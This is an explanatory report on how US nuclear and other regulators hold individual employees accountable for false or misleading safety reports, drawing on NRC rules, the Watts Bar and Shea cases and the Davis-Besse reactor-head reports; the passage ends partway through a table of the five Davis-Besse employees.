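# Personal accountability for misleading safety reports in high-hazard industries

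## Why regulators hold individuals responsible for safety reports

Regulators of hazardous industries rely largely on what companies tell them. When a company misleads its regulator about safety, the authorities usually penalise the company, but in several industries they can also fine or prosecute the individual who wrote, edited or approved the misleading statement, withdraw that person's licence, or bar them from the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, barred five employees over reports on the state of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Aviation and banking regulators have comparable powers. Whether staff at companies that develop advanced AI should face similar penalties is a newer question.

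In this report, a "safety report" is any statement about safety that a company or its staff make to a regulator, including formal filings, slides and spoken answers in meetings. Bad engineering is a separate problem, because someone who builds a poor pipe but reports its cracks accurately has not misled anyone.

### Why the regulator depends on the company

Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant sends a camera along a cooling pipe during a shutdown to look for cracks in its 50 welds. Brackets and insulation block the view of ten welds, and none of the other 40 has a crack. The engineer writes to the regulator, "The weld inspection found no cracks." The regulator has to decide whether the plant may run for another year before anyone looks again.

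Nobody from the regulator was watching the camera feed. The agency can send its own staff to a few inspections, but not to every pipe in every plant, and it can't inspect the pipes once the reactor restarts. Its decision therefore depends mostly on what the engineer wrote.

The NRC gave this dependence as its reason when it wrote a general duty of accuracy into its regulations. In the text attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), the agency secretary's record of the commissioners' vote, the NRC explained that it could not meet its statutory responsibilities without complete, accurate and timely communications from the companies it licenses. The duty was older than the regulation. In 1976 the NRC had acted against the Virginia Electric and Power Company for failing to present evidence of suspected faulting at its North Anna site during the construction permit hearings, and for not handing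 over reports by the company's geology consultant. The NRC could perhaps have paid for its own survey, but it had no way of knowing what was in the company's files.

### Why a penalty on the company may miss the person

Companies are still the usual target of enforcement. Under a draft revision of its Enforcement Policy, the NRC holds companies responsible for what their employees and contractors do, and in most cases it cites the company for an employee's violation. The agency's chairman, Wright, approved that draft with edits in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, and a revised policy took effect on 27 February (NRC, 2026). Holding the company responsible makes sense because it trains and supervises its staff and usually gains from a favourable decision.

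The engineer's first draft of the weld letter had a table showing that 40 of the 50 welds had been examined. A licensing manager cut the table because it would invite questions, and a vice president signed the letter after reading only the summary. If the regulator fines the company, shareholders pay, or customers do through their bills. The manager loses nothing unless the company imposes its own penalty, which it may not want to do after avoiding a month's shutdown.

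The fines can also be small. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, the agency issued 14 violation notices with proposed fines in 2024, totaling $188,000, or about $13,400 each. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. The comparison is rough, since the NRC also licenses small users of radioactive material, and a serious lie about a reactor would presumably draw a much larger fine than average. Still, only a large fine would be comparable to the value of staying open, and even a large fine doesn't establish which of the three people in the weld case should have acted differently.

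When regulators pursue individuals, the blame may fall on the most junior person involved. The draft policy that Wright approved offers some protection against this. The NRC will typically not act against an employee if management failures, such as poor training or inadequate procedures, led to the employee's actions, and it considers the person's position in the organisation before acting.

### False, inaccurate, incomplete and misleading statements

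A letter truthfully states, "The weld inspection found no cracks." Small changes to that wording can make the letter wrong in different ways, and regulators and courts have different terms for them.

If the engineer writes "We inspected all 50 welds and found no cracks", the statement is false. "Inaccurate" is a milder and broader word, which covers both that falsehood and a typo that turns 40 into 41, without suggesting that anybody lied. Before 1987, the NRC applied the label "material false statement" to innocent errors as well as lies. Because most people heard the label as an accusation of lying, the agency decided, in the notice that Chilk circulated, to keep it for egregious cases.

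The engineer's original sentence is incomplete because it is true but leaves out something important. It is also misleading, because an ordinary reader would believe that the company had checked the whole pipe. Incomplete statements usually mislead, but not always. If the engineer had written "no cracks in welds 1 to 40, results for the rest to follow", the letter would have been incomplete but would not have misled anyone. An engineer who discloses the ten unseen welds on page 212 of an appendix, under "access notes", has left nothing out but may well have misled the reader.

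Whether a statute prohibits only false statements or also misleading ones can determine who is liable under it. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took out three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), he told representatives of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over collection, that he had borrowed $110,000. That was the amount of one loan, and he did not mention the others. A jury convicted him under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the corporation. In March 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this law does not make it a crime to say something misleading but not false. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Thompson's statement was false. His answer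 was much like the weld letter, and a regulator that wants its rules to cover such letters needs to require completeness or forbid misleading statements.

The engineer also left out the make of the camera, but not every omission matters. An omission or falsehood is material if it is capable of influencing the regulator's decision, whether or not it did. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, which includes a long guide to the federal law on false statements, sets out the test in steps. The first steps are to establish what the person stated and what decision the agency was trying to make. The last is to determine whether the statement had a natural tendency to influence that decision, or was capable of doing so. Leaving out ten unseen welds could plainly influence a decision on whether to let the pipe run another year, but it would be immaterial if the regulator were deciding whether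 the plant's guards needed new radios. US courts have held that a statement can be material even if nobody at the agency read it or believed it, so proving that the ten welds later turned out to be sound would not help the engineer.

### What the writer knew

The law grades the writer's blame by state of mind, which is a separate question from what is wrong with the letter. In each of these versions, the engineer writes that all 50 welds passed, and only the background changes.

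1. Honest mistake: the technician's signed log shows 50 welds examined. The engineer checks it with ordinary care and passes the figure on. The log is wrong.
2. Negligence: the log has ten blank rows. A careful engineer would have noticed them, and this one did not.
3. Recklessness: the engineer notices the blank rows, realises there is a serious risk that the camera missed some welds, and sends the letter anyway because the deadline is five o'clock.
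4. Deliberate ignorance: the engineer strongly suspects that the camera missed ten welds. The technician offers to show the video. The engineer asks him to hold on to it until the letter has gone.
5. Actual knowledge: the engineer watched the inspection, counted 40 and wrote 50.

Negligence and recklessness can look identical to an observer, since the difference is whether the engineer was aware of the risk. The NRC uses its own term, "careless disregard", for conduct close to recklessness. One commissioner proposed wording for the 1987 notice that described it as going beyond simple negligence and suggesting callous indifference to one's responsibilities or to the consequences.

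The law recognizes deliberate ignorance (US lawyers more often call it wilful blindness) because people could otherwise escape responsibility by arranging not to know. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) is a patent case, but its two-part test fits the weld letter well. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The court placed this above recklessness. An engineer who simply never opens the video file probably doesn't meet the test, but asking the technician to hold the file back counts as deliberate action.

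Even actual knowledge needs careful definition, because an engineer can know a fact that the letter omits without knowing that the letter will mislead. For example, the engineer may know that the camera reached only 40 welds but think the regulator knows it too, because everyone discussed the brackets at last month's meeting.

The NRC holds companies to a stricter standard than individuals. In the North Anna case, it held that a company can be liable for a material false statement even if nobody knew it was false. It normally acts against an employee who holds no personal licence only for deliberate misconduct. Its rule on the subject, eCFR's *§ 50.5 Deliberate misconduct* (1998), covers information that the sender "knows to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC".

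The NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) acknowledged that the agency's accuracy rules applied only to licensees and applicants for licences. Other firms that send the NRC technical reports for approval were therefore accountable for deliberate errors but not for negligent ones. James Lieberman, who petitioned the NRC to widen the rules, told ExchangeMonitor, in *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 40*, that this left those firms with "a moral but no legal incentive" to get things right. He was complaining mainly about firms, but the reasoning also applies to people, because an engineer who faces no consequence for carelessness has less reason to check the figures. However, careless errors are probably far more common than lies, and people might be reluctant to tell a regulator anything if it ended careers over such errors. The NRC raised a similar concern in 1987,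 when it argued that fear of the "material false statement" label could lead people to withhold information.

A person's culpability can increase after a report is submitted. Under the draft policy that Wright approved, a company that finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on it or questions it will generally face no enforcement action. If the company discovers the error and doesn't report it, the NRC may treat an originally innocent submission as a more serious matter. For example, an engineer who unknowingly submits a wrong log is not at fault at first, but that can change if the technician later confesses and no correction is sent.

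### The sanctions and what they are for

Debarment is an order that keeps a person out of a regulated industry or role, for a term or indefinitely. Its main purpose is protective, since a regulator that cannot trust someone's word does not want to rely on it at another plant. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* lists a typical case from 2012, when the agency barred Brandon Neff, a former contract supervisor at a nuclear plant, from NRC-licensed work for three years for deliberately providing incomplete or inaccurate information. The draft policy normally limits such bans to five years but allows permanent ones. Bans are rare, and the NRC issued only one prohibition order in 2024.

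Licence action means suspending or revoking a personal licence or certificate that the work requires. It suits pilots and reactor operators, but it cannot be used against the weld engineer if the job needs no licence. A personal fine removes some of the gain, such as a bonus for restarting on schedule, and helps deter colleagues. The NRC can fine individuals but does not normally do so. Prosecution punishes and publicly condemns, and only it can lead to prison. Dismissal is the employer's decision. It is often the quickest remedy, but it does not restrict the engineer's work elsewhere, and a company that dismisses the engineer may be shielding the manager who cut the table.

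In principle, protecting the public concerns what a person might do next, while punishment concerns what the person has already done. This distinction explains why the NRC can make a ban effective before any hearing when public safety requires it or the conduct was wilful. That is reasonable as protection but would be hard to defend as punishment, because nobody has yet tested the evidence. In practice, the two purposes overlap. A five-year ban ends a 58-year-old engineer's career whatever its official purpose. The NRC also sets the length of a ban by the seriousness of the violation and the person's seniority, roughly as a judge sets a sentence, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists deterrence among the aims of the agency's enforcement.

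The distinction has a clearer effect on the standard of proof. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil and regulatory proceedings generally require only proof that something is more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" in the US and the "balance of probabilities" in Britain). Suppose the only evidence that the engineer knew about the ten welds is the technician's memory of a conversation, which the engineer denies. A tribunal that thinks the technician is probably right can uphold a ban, but a jury that thinks the same must acquit.

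### The US false-statements offence

The main federal crime in this area, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies across industries, to any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. It covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, making a materially false statement, and using a document that one knows to contain such a statement. For a false statement or document, according to the Justice Department, prosecutors must prove five elements beyond reasonable doubt:

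- the defendant made a statement, or made or used a document;
- it was false or fraudulent;
- it was material;
- the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully;
- it concerned an activity within the jurisdiction of the federal agency to which it was addressed.

The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. The maximum fine is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company, but a court can raise it to twice the gain or loss the offence caused.

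The statement can be oral, needs no oath, and need not reach the government. In *United States v. Green* (1984), an appeals court applied the section to falsified test reports given to a private firm that was building a nuclear plant under NRC regulation. An engineer who gives the plant's owner a false weld count can therefore be prosecuted, even without writing to the NRC.

Half-truths are harder to prosecute. To prove concealment, the government must show that a statute, regulation or government form required the defendant to disclose the missing fact. The NRC's completeness rule is an obvious candidate, but it binds licensees and applicants, so the engineer could argue that the duty was not theirs. An engineer charged with making a false statement could argue that it was literally true, but courts limit that defence to statements that are undisputedly true. If NRC staff would take "the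 weld inspection" to mean an inspection of all 50 welds, a jury might well find the statement false.

Courts also disagree about "wilfully". Some require only that the defendant spoke deliberately and knew the statement was false. The Justice Department takes the stricter position that the defendant must have known the conduct was, in a general sense, unlawful, and that its prosecutors should accept the burden of proving this even where local precedent requires less. Three federal appeals courts also require an intent to deceive, but most do not. Several courts accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge, so the engineer who told the technician to hold on to the video could be convicted. But the one who overlooked ten blank rows has committed no crime under this section.

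## The US nuclear rule against deliberate misconduct

The NRC can ban someone who writes a misleading weld letter under section 50.5 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.5), which covers reactors. Parallel sections cover hospitals, radiography firms and other users of radioactive material.

### What the rule forbids, and to whom

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Deliberate misconduct* section applies to companies that hold or have applied for a licence, their employees, their contractors and subcontractors (including suppliers and consultants), and those contractors' employees. It covers contractors only if they knowingly provide goods or services related to the licensed work. Individuals do not need a personal licence to be covered, so the rule applies to the weld engineer whether the plant employs them directly or hires them through an inspection firm. It would not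 cover an academic who sent the NRC false data in a public comment.

Paragraph (a)(1) forbids deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee or applicant in breach of an NRC rule, order or licence condition, or that would have done so if nobody had caught it. Paragraph (a)(2), quoted earlier, forbids knowingly submitting materially incomplete or inaccurate information to the NRC, the plant or one of the plant's contractors. In 2024, for example, the NRC cited James Bradshaw, a reactor operator at the South Texas Project plant, for giving his employer medical information that he knew was incomplete and inaccurate.

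Paragraph (c) defines deliberate misconduct, for the purposes of (a)(1), as an intentional act or omission that the person knows would put the company in breach of an NRC requirement or would violate a procedure, instruction, contract or policy of the company or its contractors. Internal procedures matter because NRC requirements often oblige a plant to follow them. In March 2025 the NRC used (a)(1) against Keith Brockman, a former reactor operator at Arkansas Nuclear One, who had deliberately ignored an operating procedure by visiting non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch.

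The people behind the weld letter come out of this differently. The engineer, whose draft disclosed the unseen welds, did nothing wrong. The licensing manager who cut the table may not have "submitted" anything, but if the manager knew that the NRC requires complete information, cutting it fits (a)(1). The vice president did submit the letter, but read only the summary and didn't know about the ten missing welds, so neither paragraph applies. A rule that depends on knowledge gives the person who signs some reason not to read too closely. (The NRC later proposed covering deliberate ignorance too, after a case at Davis-Besse.)

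Paragraph (a)(2) requires the sender to know that the information is incomplete or inaccurate, but it is less clear whether the sender must also realise that the omission or error is material. One could argue either way about whether the rule covers an engineer who knows about the missing welds but sincerely thinks the NRC won't care.

The company's own duty is in 10 CFR 50.9. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021), a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, describes it as a duty to provide and maintain information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. As with the older duty that the NRC applied at North Anna, a company can break this rule unintentionally. Intent does, however, affect the severity level the NRC assigns to the violation, from I (the worst) to IV.

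10 CFR 53.050, the *Deliberate misconduct* section for newer reactor designs, repeats 50.5 almost word for word. It also covers companies that hold or seek NRC approval for a standard reactor design, along with their staff and contractors. A start-up that designs reactors for others to build and run may never apply for an operating licence, so 50.5 alone might not cover its engineers.

### Why the NRC wanted power over individuals

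Before 1991, the NRC could act against an unlicensed employee only through the employer. It described the problem in an April 1990 proposed rule, which Evans (2002) later forwarded to an agency colleague in *Background Information*. If an employee falsified records, the NRC could cite or fine the company, or order it to remove that person from licensed work at the plant where the violation happened. The agency believed that the Atomic Energy Act already gave it authority over anyone whose conduct affected licensed activities, but its regulations did not implement that authority.

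A dismissed employee could therefore take a job at another plant, and often neither the NRC nor the new employer would know what had happened at the old one. Asking for a reference didn't necessarily help, because state laws and the fear of lawsuits made former employers reluctant to pass on anything damaging. Much of the NRC's remedy was to share the information. It could order people to tell future employers about their record, and it planned to send every power-reactor company a twice-yearly list of everyone under a current order. The agency also hoped to deter others, but it expected fewer than five cases a year against unlicensed individuals.

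The 1990 proposal was broader than the current rule in two ways. It would have covered "wilful" misconduct, which included careless disregard as well as deliberate violations. It would also have let the NRC act over wilful misconduct that broke none of its requirements but undermined its confidence in the person. Its example was drug use by staff handling radioactive material where no rule forbade it. According to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), the final rule of August 1991 covered only deliberate misconduct by licensees, contractors and their employees. The present wording, which also covers applicants for licences, dates from 1998.

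The Commission, the NRC's governing body, said in 1991 that it expected to find deliberate misconduct in only "a very few significant or egregious cases". It added that the rule covered much the same conduct as could lead to prosecution. The rule therefore made little new conduct punishable, but it allowed the NRC to bar people from nuclear work on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires.

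### From investigation to ban

Cases start with the NRC's Office of Investigations. If its investigators suspect a crime, the agency can refer the matter to the Justice Department. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) describes two employees of a contractor who falsified calibration records for equipment used to test parts of nuclear plants. After negotiations with the Justice Department in October 2023, both pleaded guilty to knowingly and wilfully falsifying the records. In January 2024 one was banned from NRC-licensed work for five years and the other for two. The 1990 proposal had given a nearly identical example, in which a testing company's employees supply false data to a plant.

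If the NRC pursues the case itself, it normally invites the person to a predecisional enforcement conference, where they can answer the allegations before the agency decides. The investigation of Joseph Shea, a TVA vice president, ran from April 2019 to January 2020. The NRC held his conference on 25 June and issued an order banning him on 24 August.

The 1990 proposal listed what the agency would weigh before issuing such an order:

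- the person's seniority, and how far management shared the blame;
- the safety consequences, and whether the person or the company gained;
- how closely anyone supervised the person, and how likely they were to be caught;
- who discovered the misconduct, how the employer responded, and whether the person admitted it.

A procedural rule, 10 CFR 2.202, governs orders. The person has 30 days to answer under oath or affirmation and to request a hearing. If the person neither requests a hearing nor receives an extension, the order becomes final. A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board conducts the hearing. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, the agency draws board members from a pool that includes lawyers, engineers and physicists, and the Commission can review their decisions.

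*In the Matter of Joseph Shea, Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020), an NRC order, sets out the terms of a typical ban. Shea could not engage in, supervise or direct NRC-licensed activities for five years. If he was doing such work for any other company, he had to stop at once, give the NRC that employer's details, and give the employer a copy of the order. If he accepted his first new job in the industry within a year after the ban ended, he had 20 days to tell the NRC who the employer was and explain why the agency should now trust him to follow its rules. The director of enforcement could relax any of these terms for good cause.

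Such a ban is severe, but it covers only licensed work. Shea stayed at TVA in a management development post unrelated to its nuclear operations. A specialist at a small inspection firm might not have that option.

### How often the NRC bans people

The NRC took 73 "escalated" enforcement actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025. These figures combine the more serious actions against companies and individuals, so they are a poor measure of personal accountability. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) named 12 people by early December. All 12 received notices of violation, which are formal findings that do not stop anyone working, and none received a ban.

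Eleven of the 12 had broken reactor rules, and the twelfth was a former radiation safety officer at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut. None worked in industrial radiography, which uses radioactive sources to find cracks in metal. Seven of the reactor cases concerned operators' licence conditions or plant procedures, and one of them involved an operator who worked under the influence of alcohol.

The NRC cited the remaining five people for deliberate misconduct. At least one case involved misreporting. The hospital officer, Mohammad Aljallad, deliberately put inaccurate survey results into a report on a contamination spill. Another of the five, Brockman, was a licensed reactor operator, so at most four were unlicensed. The forecast of fewer than five cases a year has been largely accurate.

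Bans are rarer and follow a different pattern. The NRC issued one prohibition order in 2024, evidently the one it announced that December against a former manager at Titan Inspection, a Pennsylvania radiography firm (NRC, 2024). That count doesn't seem to include the bans on the two calibration workers that January, so those probably came out of the criminal case. Adding Shea and the bans under "B" in the NRC's alphabetical list of individuals gives a small sample.

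| Year | Person | Workplace | Conduct alleged by the NRC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Michael Buhrman | Dresden nuclear plant | Carjacking; planning an armoured-car robbery | Indefinite |
| 2013 | Landon Brittain | Dresden nuclear plant | Failing to report an attempt to recruit him for the robbery; apparent part in crimes | Until he can reassure the NRC |
| 2019 | Randy Bethea | Radiography company | Radiographing his own hand | 1 year, with a longer limit on supervising |
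| 2020 | Joseph Shea | TVA head office | Retaliation against an employee | 5 years |
| 2022 | Joseph Berkich | His own radiography firm | Working in NRC territory without a licence or the required filing | 5 years |
| 2024 | Former manager | Titan Inspection | Not providing a required assistant radiographer | 3 years |

Three of the four bans since 2019 were on people in radiography. Four cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, but one plausible reason for the pattern is that radiographers often work at temporary sites with few colleagues around. The 1990 proposal used a radiographer working alone as its example of someone whose misconduct is hard to detect. Reactor operators, by contrast, work in a control room with several people and hold licences that the NRC can suspend.

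None of the bans in the table was for misleading the NRC. The agency does impose such bans, as it did on the contract supervisor Brandon Neff in 2012, but someone deciding today whether to send a misleading letter would have few recent examples to deter them.

### Watts Bar: notices for three people and a smaller fine

In November 2015, operators at TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee were restarting Unit 1 after a maintenance outage. According to the NRC (2020), they departed from plant procedures and did not properly record their actions in the control room log. Shift managers failed to check that the logs were accurate, and TVA then gave the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information about the event. On 6 November 2020, the NRC proposed fines of $903,471 against TVA and issued notices of violation to two managers and an operator.

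Of the total, the NRC proposed $300,000 for poor log-keeping and for not following the procedure for the residual heat removal system, which cools a reactor after shutdown. It proposed another $300,000 for the way the plant had revised its startup instructions, and the remaining $303,471 for the inaccurate information, under 50.9. A further violation, over decision-making that was not cautious enough, carried no fine. In December TVA denied that the operating violations were wilful, but it did not dispute that it had wilfully violated 50.9.

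In July 2021 the NRC largely accepted this. It maintained that all the violations had occurred, but it no longer considered the procedural and log-keeping violations wilful. It also rated the heat-removal and startup-instruction violations as having very low safety significance. The agency withdrew both $300,000 fines and left the reporting fine unchanged, reducing the total from $903,471 to $303,471.

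TVA was therefore left with a fine for what it told the NRC about the startup, but not for the startup itself. That seems reasonable given how much the agency depends on what companies tell it. In the same letter, the NRC complained that some TVA staff had not communicated with "candor, clarity, and integrity", which had complicated its review and delayed its understanding of the events. The $303,471 fine is still small, since a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns that much in under eight hours at the electricity price assumed earlier.

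The NRC did not say in its announcement why it chose notices over bans. The passage of time may be part of the reason, since it is hard to argue that the public urgently needs protection from someone over a log entry made five years ago. If so, slow investigations make it harder for the NRC to impose bans, its strongest sanction.

### Joseph Shea and punishment before a hearing

The case against Shea concerned retaliation, but it tested what the NRC must show about a person's knowledge and whether it can ban someone before a hearing. Both questions matter just as much in cases about misleading reports.

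In March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained to Shea that five employees were harassing her. One of the five, Beth Wetzel, then told Shea that Henderson used TVA's internal processes to punish people. TVA's lawyers examined the dispute and recommended that Wetzel leave. An internal review board concluded that the company could dismiss her for non-discriminatory reasons. Wetzel went on paid leave in October 2018 and lost her job in January 2019.

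NRC staff concluded that Shea had acted partly because Wetzel had raised concerns about a "chilled work environment", where people are afraid to speak up. NRC rules protect employees who raise such concerns. The staff's order banning Shea took effect immediately, before any hearing. He could ask a board to set aside the immediate effect, but the ban stayed in force while the board decided. To defend the immediate effect, the staff needed only "adequate evidence", which the NRC compares to probable cause, the standard US police must meet to make an arrest. This is less than showing that the misconduct probably happened.

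The staff still lost. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020), two of the three judges held that the staff needed adequate evidence that Shea actually knew his conduct would put TVA in violation, and that his knowing the rule against retaliation was not enough. The staff conceded that they had no direct evidence of his intent. They argued that the lawyers' report and the internal review had served as cover, but the majority found no evidence for this and noted that the staff had only promised to show it later.

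The third judge, William Froehlich, thought the majority had required too much. He considered it enough that Shea understood, or should have understood, his duties under the rules and had intentionally dismissed Wetzel in part for raising concerns. He pointed to sworn statements from more than 20 people and to the short time between her complaints and her dismissal. He also objected that the majority was weighing disputed documents before the hearing at which both sides could contest them. His approach resembles the formula Evans gave her colleague in 2002, which combined knowledge of a controlling rule with conduct that violates it.

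The majority's reading fits the text of 50.5 better, since paragraph (c) requires that the person "knows" the act would cause a violation. But Froehlich's worry about proof is serious. People rarely write down an improper motive, and the staff complained that under Shea's standard anyone could defeat a case simply by denying it. The majority replied that it was relying on the two internal reviews, not on Shea's denial. That reply could help people accused of misreporting, such as a licensing manager who had the company's lawyers approve the shortened weld letter. The manager could say, as Shea did, that the advice shows an honest belief that the action was proper.

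The board's ruling in Shea's favour did not immediately lift his ban, because it had no effect until the Commission had considered it, which took until 15 January 2021. By then the ban had been in force for 144 days, 73 of them after the ruling. The NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*, a letter to TVA, records that in light of the Commission's decision the staff rescinded the deliberate-misconduct findings behind three of the four related violations against the company. The finding behind one of those three was the only basis for Shea's ban. The NRC had rated that violation most severely because of his seniority, according to Nuclear Employer Alert, a law-firm newsletter.

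The NRC's case against TVA failed later that year. The agency had imposed a penalty of $606,942 for the four violations, including the one over Wetzel's dismissal. In November 2021 a different board ruled for TVA on three of them without a full hearing. Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), an account by TVA's lawyers, says that the NRC staff then dropped the fourth. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) confirms that the staff withdrew the whole action, including the penalty.

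The NRC had changed the rules for these challenges before Shea brought his. In 2014 it proposed to clarify that the staff, not the banned person, must persuade the board that adequate evidence supports the order and that immediate effect is justified. It also proposed to clarify that the presiding judge could call witnesses to testify in person. The agency issued its final rule in October 2015, and the board in Shea's case put the burden on the staff accordingly. The change may well have helped him win, but he still had to wait for the Commission.

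The NRC defends immediate orders on the ground that safety comes first. When it revised the procedure in 1992, it acknowledged that someone might lose a job while the case was pending, but gave more weight to the effects of safety violations. Shea argued that the order denied him due process, and the board rejected that claim entirely. He had been able to give his side at the conference in June. But the staff issued the order 19 months after Wetzel's dismissal and seven months after their own investigation ended, and it is hard to see why the public could wait that long but not a few more months for a hearing. The argument for acting at once would be much stronger against an engineer who was still sending the NRC false weld counts, because the agency might rely on the next false count before a board could meet.

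## Davis-Besse: five nuclear employees barred over reports on a reactor

A real case closely resembles the weld letter. In autumn 2001 FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, told the NRC about past camera inspections of its reactor but left out much of what the cameras had failed to see. The NRC let the reactor keep running, and a few months later the company found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the top of it. The NRC then ordered five employees barred from nuclear work. A jury convicted one of them, David Geisen, over essentially the same reports, but an NRC board set aside his ban because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the reports were false.

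### The question about cracked nozzles

Davis-Besse has a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its fuel in a steel vessel with a removable lid called the head. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head and carry the control rod drives. The cooling water contains boric acid, which leaves a crust wherever the water leaks out and dries. Some of the crust at Davis-Besse came from flanges, which are joints above the head that had a history of leaking. The plant treated these leaks as a maintenance job. A cracked nozzle is much more serious, because the nozzles help hold the coolant in, and a crack all the way round one could in the worst case break it off.

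Operators had already found leaking nozzles at other plants, including Oconee in South Carolina, when the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of all pressurised water reactors on 3 August 2001. According to the NRC's (2006) order against Geisen, the NRC asked them what inspections they had carried out at each plant in the previous four years, what they had found, and whether anything had blocked the view of the bare metal. They had to answer in writing and under oath. The NRC wanted plants like Davis-Besse to have their nozzles inspected by 31 December, but FirstEnergy hoped to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown in early 2002.

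The question about blocked views was awkward for Davis-Besse. A structure around the head had only 18 small openings at the bottom, through which workers pushed a camera to inspect the metal. Old boric acid also lay on the head. If a thick crust from a leaking flange covers the base of a nozzle, a camera cannot show whether the nozzle is leaking underneath.

### The company's claims and the actual inspections

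FirstEnergy replied in three letters, and its staff briefed NRC officials by telephone and in person. The table compares the main claims about past inspections with the NRC staff's later findings. Geisen eventually agreed in a written stipulation that some of his statements were false, but he denied knowing this when he made them.

| Date in 2001 | Claim to the NRC | What the NRC staff later found |
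|---|---|---|
| 4 September, letter | "No visible evidence of nozzle leakage was detected" in 2000 | Boric acid had prevented the company from inspecting all the nozzles in 2000, and had impeded access in 1998 |
| 3 October, telephone call | The company had inspected 100% of the head in 2000, although it could not reach some areas | Deposits had hidden a significant number of nozzles |
| 11 October, briefing | Videos showed that all nozzles were "free from 'popcorn' type boron deposits", a sign of nozzle leaks | The company had been unable to inspect all the nozzles |
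| 17 October, letter | The company had viewed 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000 | It had not viewed those numbers; an internal report put the 1996 inspection at 50 to 60% of the head |
| 30 October, letter | Labelled photographs showed particular nozzles | Many showed a different nozzle, several were copies of other images with new labels, and none showed the heavy deposits |

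FirstEnergy was franker in its letter of 17 October than in its earlier claims. It reported that it had not seen 24 of the nozzles in 2000, although Geisen had spoken of a 100% inspection two weeks before the letter. It said that boron had also hidden 19 of those 24 in 1998. For those 19, the company claimed only a view from 1996, and it conceded in a note that nobody could match the 1996 footage to particular nozzles. An NRC reviewer could have asked how the company knew those nozzles were sound, but was much less likely to know about the internal report from 1996.

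An earlier draft of the slides for the 11 October briefing had acknowledged that boron "precluded the visual inspection of some CRDM penetrations", meaning nozzles. According to the NRC, the slides that the company presented did not disclose that it had been unable to inspect them all. The change was similar to the licensing manager's removal of the table in the weld example, although the order against Geisen did not identify who had changed the slides.

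On 9 November Geisen also spoke to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the NRC. He told them that the 1998 and 2000 videos gave a poor view because the camera pointed upwards, and that the 1996 video was better. NRC staff later objected that all three tapes were useful, since each showed how much boron was on the head and how hard it was to clean.

### What the company found in 2002

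The NRC staff had decided that the September letter did not justify running the plant past the end of the year. They changed their minds, partly because of the later letters and meetings, and let it run until 16 February 2002.

After the shutdown, ultrasonic tests found cracks in three nozzles. On 6 March the company discovered a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide beside one of them. Boric acid leaking through cracked nozzles had dissolved the full 6.63-inch thickness of the head's structural steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about a quarter of an inch thick, held in the coolant there.

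Nobody who wrote to the NRC in 2001 appears to have known about the cavity. The NRC staff argued that FirstEnergy's employees knew how much of the reactor head they hadn't seen and misinformed the agency about it. The omission was material even without the cavity, because the NRC was deciding whether the nozzles needed inspecting before the new year.

### Penalties for the company

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in April 2005 for violations linked to the damage and for giving the agency incomplete and false information (NRC, 2006). The company also agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

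At the electricity price assumed earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have taken in about $45 million in the 47 days between 31 December and 16 February. The two payments totaled $33.45 million, so they were on the same scale as the value of staying open, unlike the fine at Watts Bar. The damage cost far more than the penalties, because Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which at the same price means about $700 million in lost sales.

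That loss was probably a weak deterrent to misleading the NRC. The corrosion must have been well advanced by autumn 2001, so an honest letter might have led to an earlier shutdown of nearly the same length.

### Sanctions on the five employees

The NRC ordered a ban on Andrew Siemaszko in April 2005 and on the other four employees in January 2006. All five orders arose from the condition of the reactor head or the reports about it, but the employees had very different jobs. The table draws on the NRC release and, for who drafted the September letter, on Geisen's account to the NRC's board in *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen* (2009).

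| Person | Job | Part in the events | Ban ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Siemaszko | System engineer | Responsible for cleaning and inspecting the head in 2000; helped draft the answer about past inspections | 5 years, if upheld after a hearing |
| Prasoon Goyal | Senior design engineer | Helped draft the same answer | 1 year |
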